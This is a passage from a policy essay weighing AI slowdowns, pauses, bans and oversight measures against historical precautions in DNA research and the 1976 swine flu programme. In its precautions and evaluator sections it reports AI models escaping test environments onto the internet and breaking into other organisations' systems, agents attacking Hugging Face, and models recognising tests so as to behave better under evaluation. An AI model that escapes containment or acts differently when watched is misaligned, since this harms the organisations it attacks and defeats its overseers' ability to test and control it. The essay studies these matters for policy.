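They also reply to Jones's point about mortality that AI threatens humanity far more than the other causes of extinction it might remove. But Jones was counting ordinary deaths, such as those from cancer and heart disease, which are far more common than extinctions.

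Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay for safety if nobody could stop development. They use a coefficient of 1, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years' consumption, so the answer depends much less on the inflated value. They find that people would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 1% chance of extinction at the takeover and another 1% chance 50 years later. With growth of 30% and a 3% discount rate, people would give up about 25%. In an economy growing that fast, this is about as bad as starting the boom a year late. To remove a 10% chance of extinction at the takeover, people should accept a delay of about eight years. Both figures assume that the delay would remove the risk completely, which no delay guarantees.

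### Delay as a chance to learn

So far the comparison has been between building advanced AI and never building it, but a slowdown would delay it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk as far as it can. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which summarises and extends Jones's paper for effective altruists, added the option of a pause. Its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025 and then found that some pause was best in certain cases.

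In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns over time how dangerous a technology is, and that some of the damage can't be undone. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up if the harms turn out to be small. If the damage grows with the technology's power, it can be best to adopt a more productive technology more slowly. Gradual adoption works for harms that appear early, such as fraud or medical errors. It works less well for loss of control, because years of safe use of weak systems may reveal little about strong ones.

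Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate, considered when to build advanced AI in a 2026 paper. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who will die of old age if nobody builds it. With invented numbers, someone who has 40 years left and could expect 400 if AI went well would gain years on average from any gamble with less than a 90% chance of death. Long delays therefore lose many expected years of life, while short ones lose few. Bostrom thinks it is often best to move quickly until the AI is nearly ready and then pause, when researchers can study the system that worries them.

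### What the extra time must achieve

Gan tested this kind of timing in the paper where he fitted a model to the AI Futures Project's judgements. He asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a set limit and to end the delay by a deadline. The deadline represents the lead over a rival, who would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's AI companies stopped.

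In one model, people face some danger every month they run the current AI system and additional danger each time a company builds a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so a slowdown that produces no safety research makes a catastrophe more likely.

The scenario starts when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when it beats top experts at virtually everything. This takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. The risk ceiling of just under 5% a month for three companies together is not strict. Without safety research, the danger from the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company uses all its computing power for safety research, or about 17 months in total. That fits within the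 deadline unless safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, in which case no plan can meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

One plan that works if research is at least 69% as productive has the company put all its computing power into safety for a year. The company then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it rather than half, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over, so they lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

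In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. A similar pause that starts after about month 17 raises the risk, because a dangerous system is already running and little development remains that the new knowledge could make safer. Bostrom favors waiting because researchers learn more from stronger systems. But Gan finds that pausing at the start is best even if their work becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting helps only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as AI improves. The best time to pause is then around month nine, which leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%.

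None of this shows that a pause would work. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research from the forecasters' guess that outside assessment and a cap on risk would lower the danger from 75% to about 40%. But he gets the same thresholds for the required productivity if the full-speed risk is below 75% and the ceiling falls in proportion.

### Resilience instead of a slowdown

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against slowing AI development. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies, hospitals and courts adopt new methods slowly and have to make them safe first. They also argue that intelligence doesn't by itself give a system power, so a clever system can do little damage if people limit what it can access, check its work and keep the authority to act. They think companies and regulators can improve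 these controls as AI spreads.

They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to absorb shocks from any source, for example by finding and repairing software flaws sooner. They argue that restricting AI to a few approved companies would reduce resilience, because everyone would depend on those companies, and one failure or theft could undo the protection. They also warn that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures designed for superintelligence would worsen its ordinary risks by concentrating power.

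The record partly supports the view that AI's effects will arrive slowly. AI has advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, yet economists can't find a large effect on growth or jobs. But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come from widespread use. A company can use its own AI to build a stronger AI without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it, and the 2026 incidents took place during companies' own tests. Resilience would limit the damage from a stolen password or a new virus but do much less against a system that can outthink the people defending against it.

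Resilience takes time to build, so slowing AI development would help it. The two policies conflict mainly if slowing down requires the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear, or uses up the political support that resilience needs.

### Pacing

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that researchers could learn too little from the AI systems of 2023, because those systems couldn't act coherently on their own and had little ability to deceive people or attack computers. He compares studying them for signs of danger to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

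He is probably right about laboratory research. But the letter also wanted the companies to agree on safety rules and let outside experts check that they followed them. None of that required powerful AI, and the first step in Amodei's own plan, evaluators from outside who work inside the company with the access of an employee, could have started in 2023. (It didn't require a pause either.)

AI's growing role in its own development and the attacks by OpenAI's agents changed his mind. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Today's systems are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. After the evaluators, he wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of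 development, and then governments to seek an agreement with China.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law based on this. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, the evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

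Altman and Musk both support pacing AI development, and Altman also promised to admit evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks. A company can evidently stop for a short time, but two weeks is much less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. He called the warnings a hoax and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. He said that some "guardrails" were possible, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei replies that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little advantage. He compares a speed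 limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

Slowing down without China's agreement works only if the lead is large enough. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead over the closest rival at four to eight months, and expects a rival to need about a year to close it. A slowdown of a few months is short enough to fit within that time, but one of two years needs China's agreement.

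China's reaction so far is discouraging. Chinese state media called the push to slow AI development an American strategy to contain China, while Trump called it a conspiracy that benefits China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). The Chinese suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Those controls make it safer for American companies to slow down alone, but harder to persuade China to join them. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier than limiting the pace of development.

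David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, suspects that the AI companies want rules that would hold back newer competitors. He told them to slow down by themselves if their unreleased models scared them, and said they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. He may well be right about the lawsuits, and that fear gives companies a good reason to be careful about harms they could be made to pay for, but no court could make anyone pay for extinction. A company that slows down alone also leaves its competitors free to carry on, which is why Amodei wants coordination.

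Mowshowitz objects from the other side. He says the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. He also wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined. If Amodei wouldn't, the race with China isn't his main objection to a pause, and his case depends on his belief that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei never explains that belief.

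### A ban on superintelligence

Yudkowsky, Soares and Miotti want governments to prohibit superintelligence altogether. Hinton and Bengio signed a related statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

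Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to give a very capable AI the goals its makers intend. With most technologies, engineers learn from accidents, but an AI that had escaped human control would not let anyone switch it off and try again, so the method must work the first time. If safety research is as unproductive as supporters of a ban believe, they are right, according to Gan's model, that a one-year slowdown can't keep the danger below any strict limit.

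With a ban on superintelligence, people would give up less than it sounds, because they could keep using existing AI, including for medical research. Governments could enforce the ban, at least for now, because training the most advanced AI requires large data centres full of chips that few companies can make. The ban might fail if better methods reduce the computing power required, or if a government builds a secret laboratory. Only the least careful developers would then still be working on superintelligence.

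The case for a ban depends heavily on the estimate of the risk. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and AI lengthens life as much as Jones imagines, a 5% risk is worth taking and a 50% risk is not. But this comparison treats the risk as fixed. Someone who thinks five years of research would cut a 5% risk to 1% could sensibly want a temporary ban, as long as it didn't last fifty years instead.

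### Could an overreaction be permanent?

In a November 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom welcomed the new attention to AI's dangers but said he had begun to fear that it would go too far. He thought it would be a tragedy if humanity never developed advanced AI. He still considered a permanent ban unlikely, but more likely than he had before.

Governments can lift a ban on AI development if it proves mistaken, whereas extinction is irreversible. A ban would be permanent only if it survived every change of government in every capable country, but a single catastrophe could cause extinction. Other things being equal, this is a good reason to risk an unnecessary ban rather than extinction.

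Banning AI could be a terrible mistake even if the ban were temporary. American utilities didn't complete a reactor ordered after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident until 2023, partly because of cost and partly because of fear. If a ban on AI lasted 50 years, and AI would have halved the death rate, about 1.5 billion people would die who might have lived longer. Counting only deaths, that is as bad as a 19% chance of human extinction.

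Jones's limits on acceptable extinction risk help weigh the danger that a slowdown becomes a permanent ban. If it is worth risking at most a 29% chance of extinction to get safe AI that doubles lifespans, then never getting it is as bad as a 29% chance of extinction. A one-in-ten chance that a slowdown becomes permanent is therefore equivalent to at most 2.9 percentage points of extinction risk, or about 0.5 points if AI would only make people richer. For someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a year's slowdown to halve it, the five-point reduction outweighs the 2.9 points and the 0.4 for the year's delay. For someone who puts the risk at 3%, even removing all of it wouldn't be enough, unless they think a permanent ban is less likely than one in ten.

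Bostrom might reply that Jones's figure is too small, because he thinks all the best futures for humanity depend on advanced AI. If never getting it is nearly as bad as extinction, a one-in-ten chance of a permanent ban is as bad as adding almost ten percentage points to the risk of extinction. People who believe this should want a slowdown that is hard to extend.

A rule that slows AI development could last too long or end too soon, depending on how it is written. The 2025 statement would keep a ban in place until there is a broad consensus on safety. That might never happen, since AI researchers' estimates of the danger run from 0% to more than 50%, and they may still disagree after the problem is solved. A law that lapses after two years unless legislators renew it is less likely to become a permanent ban, but it might lapse just as AI becomes most dangerous. Legislators could reduce that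 risk by voting on renewal a year before the law ends, to leave time to replace it.

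## Choosing precautions for a research field

Slowing AI development, or banning part of it, would affect almost everyone who uses the technology. Most precautions are narrower. Researchers who run a risky kind of experiment can add safeguards to it, leave the rest of their field alone, and change the safeguards as they learn more. Molecular biologists did this in the 1970s, when they feared their work might spread new diseases. The danger turned out to be tiny, and people still argue about whether the biologists overreacted.

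### The 1974 moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different species. In a typical experiment, they cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA, add a gene from another species, such as a frog, and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. Scientists first reported the technique in 1972 (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*).

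Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with genes from SV40, a tumour virus. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and was used in most laboratories. Berg had no plans to put them there, but he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he stopped the work. Many of the people taking up such work were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemicals and had never learned a microbiologist's safety habits.

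In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the hazards had been assessed. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only that scientists think carefully before putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, which was a much larger class of experiments. They also wanted the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to study the risks, and an international meeting early the next year.

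The 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" based its call for a moratorium on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and acknowledged that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or lost. Many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the moratorium. The letter limited the moratorium's scope, admitted its drawbacks and stated what would end it, which is most of what separates caution from panic. The signatories could not estimate the probability of harm, though. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the letter and later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations.

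### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to lift the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. The scientists had very little data, and *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) describes James Watson heckling that nobody could even measure the risks.

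The participants at Asilomar could rank experiments by risk. Moving genes between two harmless bacteria that already swap genes in nature creates little that is new, but giving a gut bacterium a toxin gene might make it deadly. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* therefore recommends matching the effectiveness of containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible, with four levels of each.

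At the lowest level of risk, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat or smoke at the bench. At the next, they also couldn't suck liquids into glass tubes by mouth. Moderate-risk work needed gloves, air pressure low enough that air flowed into the room, and bacteria that grew poorly outside a laboratory. High-risk work needed airlocks, a shower on the way out and treatment of all waste. A few kinds of experiment were to be postponed whatever the precautions, including work with genes from the most dangerous germs and any batch above ten litres that could make a harmful product.

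The meeting's best idea was to weaken the bacteria. A spill matters much less if the organism can't live outside the laboratory. The organisers thought such strains could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They also expected to be wrong about the details, so they wanted the standards to start strict and change with the evidence. They asked for experiments on basic unknowns, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive in nature.

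NIH turned this into guidelines in 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 (an ordinary hospital laboratory) to P4 (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves), and a biological level, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12. EK2 meant a strain altered so that only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the lab. For EK3, researchers had to confirm that survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

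The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, but NIH paid for most of the research and could stop paying. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules, and most companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject, several of which would have covered industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

### Relaxing the rules

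In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the K-12 strain of E. coli was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA couldn't turn it into a dangerous germ. NIH lowered most of the containment levels in December 1978 and exempted the safest experiments. It also let anyone propose a change, which the advisory committee then had to debate in public. For the next few years NIH revised the rules about every three months.

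According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), NIH cut the physical containment for many K-12 experiments in January 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted the strain, which about 80% of all studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

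By 1995 scientists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and nobody had documented any harm to public health. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) accept that the people who had seen no danger were right. They still defend their caution, because rules that began strict and loosened over time let the research continue and helped avoid restrictive national legislation.

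They helped to organise the meeting, so they are judging their own work, but the comparison supports them. The moratorium delayed a few kinds of experiment for seven months, which was a small sacrifice to guard against even a small chance of a new epidemic. The end of the process was handled less well. Four years passed between the agreement at Falmouth that K-12 was harmless and the exemption, and during that time researchers had to maintain containment that the experts no longer thought necessary.

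### What the biologists left out

Cobb, a historian of genetic engineering, points to two subjects that nobody debated at the 1975 Asilomar meeting. One was biological weapons, although the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme and members of its friendly delegation were involved in it. The other was money. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly taken out a patent on a key technique. If that had come out, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

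Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies technology policy, objects to who attended the Asilomar meeting. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises her argument that the meeting taught scientists to think that only experts should guide the rules and that physical harm is the main thing to prevent. Governments in poorer countries later fought over the ownership of genetically modified crops, and some banned them, for reasons the biologists had not considered.

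Berg and Singer reply that they left ethics and law out on purpose, because time was short and the applications were still speculative. That is a fair reason for a four-day meeting but a weaker one for the NIH committee, whose original 14 members were all scientists. The committee had no rule until 1978 requiring that at least six of its 25 members come from fields such as law and public health.

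Outsiders were able to judge the precautions for recombinant DNA research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for six months and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. Talbot reports that they heard more than 75 hours of testimony and then recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with a few additions.

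### A ladder for AI research

Comparable precautions for AI range from work that costs almost nothing to limits that would delay the whole industry. Shulman and Thornley's valuation of American lives gives a rough way to put a dollar value on them. By their conservative figures, reducing the chance of a global catastrophe in the next ten years by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $65 billion to Americans. The costs in the table below are guesses for the whole industry over ten years. The third column shows how high the risk of an AI catastrophe per decade must be for a measure to be worth its cost, if it removes 1% of that risk.

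| Precaution | Cost over ten years | Worth it above | In use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people on early problems | $0.1 billion | 0.0015% | Yes, many times over |
| Safety sections in papers | $0.25 billion | 0.004% | In part |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | $6 billion | 0.09% | Yes, at the largest companies |
| Restricted publication or access | $10 billion | 0.15% | Sometimes |
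| Stronger security | $20 billion | 0.3% | In part |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | $3 billion | 0.05% | Just begun |
| Limits on certain experiments | $1,000 billion | 15% | Hardly at all |

The superforecasters, who put the risk at about 0.05% a decade, should accept the first two measures and perhaps the evaluators. Someone who puts it at 1%, as Toby Ord roughly does, should accept everything except the limits on experiments. But those limits would surely remove more than 1% of the danger if they worked at all. If they removed a fifth of it, they would be worth $1 trillion at a risk of about 0.8% a decade.

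The 1% assumption is too high for safety sections, in which researchers describe how their results might cause harm. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required such a statement in 2020 and by 2025 asked about harms in a checklist. Writing a safety section takes perhaps half a day. If it removes only 0.01% of the risk, it is worth doing only when the risk is above about 0.4% a decade, so a sceptic who thinks the risk is lower could reasonably skip it. The best argument for writing one is a point the Asilomar organisers made about containment, that people should think about safety while they are still designing the experiment.

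The largest AI companies now routinely test whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon or break into computers. These tests can be dangerous too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. The mistake was too little containment, the equivalent of a biologist in 1976 doing P3 work in a P1 room.

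When tests find something alarming, a company can withhold the model, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026, or limit who may use it. Customers then go without it, and independent scientists can't examine it. Security matters because a thief who copies a model gets it without the developer's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the protection of its Claude Opus 4 model, partly by capping how much data could leave the computers that store it. The main drawback of this kind of control is that it also slows down the company's own researchers.

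The Indian Express reports that Amodei hopes the United States and China might one day agree on a "speed limit" for AI systems improving themselves. This is the closest equivalent to the 1975 list of postponed experiments, but no such limit exists, and a general one would be very expensive. The biologists' list was short and specific. A similar list for AI might forbid testing hacking skills on any machine with a route to the internet, or letting an AI system start training its successor before a person has approved the plan. Rules like these might cost $10 billion rather than $1 trillion, and at that price they are worth having if the risk is 0.15% a decade.

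### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators are relatively cheap. The table assumes 100 of them at each of six companies, each costing $500,000 a year. They still rank near the top of the ladder because a company that admits them gives up some control over what the public learns about it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for having outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. They couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Testing a model also can't show whether a company's monitoring covers everything its models do internally, or how its staff respond to a warning. Apollo tests AI systems and hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest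 in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face example is strong.

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently, with the right to publish what they found. A month later the company announced that it had started with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can ask them to cut only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

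UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material it has had to remove and whether it agrees with the removal. METR is the only group on the highest of three tiers. Others, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outside evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

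Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He would still rather have six than none. The number is easy to raise, but a harder problem to fix is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its inspectors.

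### Laws that apply only to large companies

Legislators try to keep AI rules in proportion by limiting whom they cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold for its main requirements.

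Paperwork has a fixed cost, so it burdens small companies more. If complying takes $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 20% for one that brings in $10 million. Amodei cites both laws as examples of how to spare small firms. But Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that the threshold frees them from higher compliance costs. He thinks legislators should judge a bill by what happens to actual companies rather than by its wording.

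The start-ups could be right in a few ways. California's lighter duties apply regardless of a company's revenue, large customers may demand the same documents from small suppliers, and a firm approaching $500 million in revenue has to prepare before it reaches that threshold. None of this should trouble an ordinary start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, because training a covered model is very expensive.

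A better objection is that revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing could train a very capable model and escape the heavier duties. The DNA guidelines based containment requirements on the experiment, so a small university had to meet the same standard as Harvard for the same work. Frazier also complains that many state AI laws have no expiry date and don't collect enough evidence to show whether they work. Revising the rules every few months, as NIH did, would address much of that complaint.

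### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Under the accord, companies should have four layers of protection: controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

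The companies met officials on 3 December and set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

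The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could both pass after very different examinations. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and the accord will be much more useful if they do. Even so, the burden is small enough that someone who puts the risk far below 1% could sign it in good conscience.

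### Where the comparison with DNA breaks down

The biologists could treat containment as safety because they didn't intend to release the organisms. Marken observes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that this approach fails for organisms that people mean to release, such as genetically modified crops. The 1976 guidelines prohibited deliberate release, whereas AI companies make their money by releasing models. A company that runs a model on its own computers is better placed than a biologist who has spilled something, because it can watch how people use the model and switch it off. But it can't take back a model that it has published for anyone to download.

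Biologists could also learn about the danger in ways that AI researchers can't. K-12 was a single strain that changed little from year to year, so one finding could justify relaxing the rules for 80% of the field. Each new AI model differs from the last, so evidence that one is safe is only weak evidence that a more capable successor is. Apollo Research lists among the limits of testing that a model may recognise a test, which could lead it to behave better than usual. Tests that fed bacteria to mice didn't have this problem. AI researchers also have no equivalent of EK2, a version of the K-12 system that was useful in the laboratory but almost certain to fail outside it.

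NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for the work. AI companies and their investors fund their own research, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Cobb goes too far in concluding that people must debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and that it is already too late to do much about AI. Six companies have since agreed to audits, and one has let METR's staff in, though both steps came after their AI agents had attacked other people's computers.

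The timing of precautions may matter most. The biologists began with strict rules while only a few groups were planning the experiments, and loosened them as evidence came in. AI companies began with almost no rules and have added them after accidents, when each rule costs far more to adopt. The biologists' seven-month halt in 1974 delayed some research papers, whereas a halt of the same length in 2026 would affect OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined revenue has passed $100 billion a year. It would still cost little to restrict experiments that hardly anyone has started, such as having an AI system design the next model entirely by itself.

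## Fixing in advance what will change the response

The molecular biologists relaxed their rules as they learned how small the danger was, and the AI companies tightened theirs after accidents. People decide more honestly which findings justify such changes before the findings arrive, while they have no money or reputation at stake. A trigger is an observation, named in advance, that obliges an institution to tighten or relax its precautions. The American government named no triggers in 1976 when it set out to vaccinate the whole country against a new flu.

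### The swine flu programme

Early in 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu after refusing to go to hospital and going on an overnight hike. The virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Thirteen men at the camp fell ill with it, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. Nobody could find a case elsewhere that hadn't come from a pig.

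A year later a new health secretary asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to work out what the government had done next. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes a meeting of the government's vaccine advisers on 10 March. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't state or debate these numbers. Russell Alexander, a public health professor from Seattle, asked at what point the government should switch from preparing to vaccinate everybody to stockpiling the vaccine, but he didn't get an answer.

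David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote the proposal that went to President Gerald Ford. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, and they needed to know within two weeks whether to order more eggs. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine, since injections couldn't begin before the summer, but Sencer put both decisions into one recommendation and called it "go or no go". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability of a pandemic, an official told him it was unknown. The same day, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans.

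Mathews later explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough reason to act if there was time. By that rule, a one-in-a-million risk calls for the same programme as a one-in-five risk.

The injections began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had received one by mid-December. Doctors found only one new case of swine flu with no obvious link to pigs, in Missouri. In late November a health official in Minnesota began hearing of vaccinated people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed. The vaccine seemed to multiply the risk of the disorder by about eleven, but the risk was still only one in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was one in two million.

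The people at these meetings were calm and well qualified, but the programme was not based on a stated estimate and had no rule for stopping. Both gaps are among the features that separate panic from caution.

### Making the vaccine and giving it

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have ordered the vaccine in March but held off on the injections until a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They would have liked the advisers to state probabilities, because advisers who gave different numbers would have had to explain why. Doctors disliked stating probabilities, so the book instead recommends asking an expanded form of Russell Alexander's question: what evidence, about what, would make us change course, and to what?

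They also wanted officials to write down the plan's assumptions, such as one dose per person, quick acceptance by the public and no need for new liability laws. Several proved wrong within months. Children turned out to need two doses, and the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. Officials did review the programme in June and July. But the only uncertainty Ford had mentioned in March was whether a pandemic would come, and as long as his advisers told him it was still possible, he had no grounds for changing his mind.

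CDC staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine and had a reasonable argument against it. The vaccine takes two weeks to work, and flu can spread through a city in that time and cross the country by air. Leading sceptics in the states replied that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the disease had come back.

For a rough calculation, suppose a pandemic would have killed one American in 10,000, or about 21,000 people, and that the vaccine always worked (both assumptions are invented). The vaccine itself would have killed about 100 people if everybody had taken it. Counting only deaths, vaccinating everybody beats doing nothing if the chance of a pandemic is above 0.5%. If waiting for a second outbreak would have made half the protection come too late, vaccinating at once beats waiting when the chance is above about 1%. The advisers' estimates of 2% to 20% would have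 justified vaccinating at once in March, even if they had known about the side effect. By October, after a summer with no new outbreak, anyone whose estimate had fallen below 1% should have preferred to wait, but nobody could see such a fall because nobody had written down an estimate.

Sencer lost his job in 1977, but Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, still defended the decision, arguing that when lives are at stake it is "better to err on the side of overreaction". The programme cost $137 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. This is a good argument for making the vaccine, but a weaker one for injecting it month after month when the disease had not spread. Sencer and Millar also acknowledge that the decision to begin immunisation is open to "serious question and debate". They add that a programme becomes harder to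 change or stop once a president has announced it as his own.

Neustadt and Fineberg admit that waiting has a drawback. Scientists couldn't tell from a laboratory sample how deadly a flu virus was, so a trigger based on deaths means people somewhere have to die first. Such a trigger is useless for a danger that might kill everyone.

### Thresholds for AI models

AI companies try to get round this by acting on what a model can do in tests, before anyone has used it to cause harm. The largest have published safety frameworks, which set a capability threshold, a way of testing for it, and safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches it.

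Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one required, which the company called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development.

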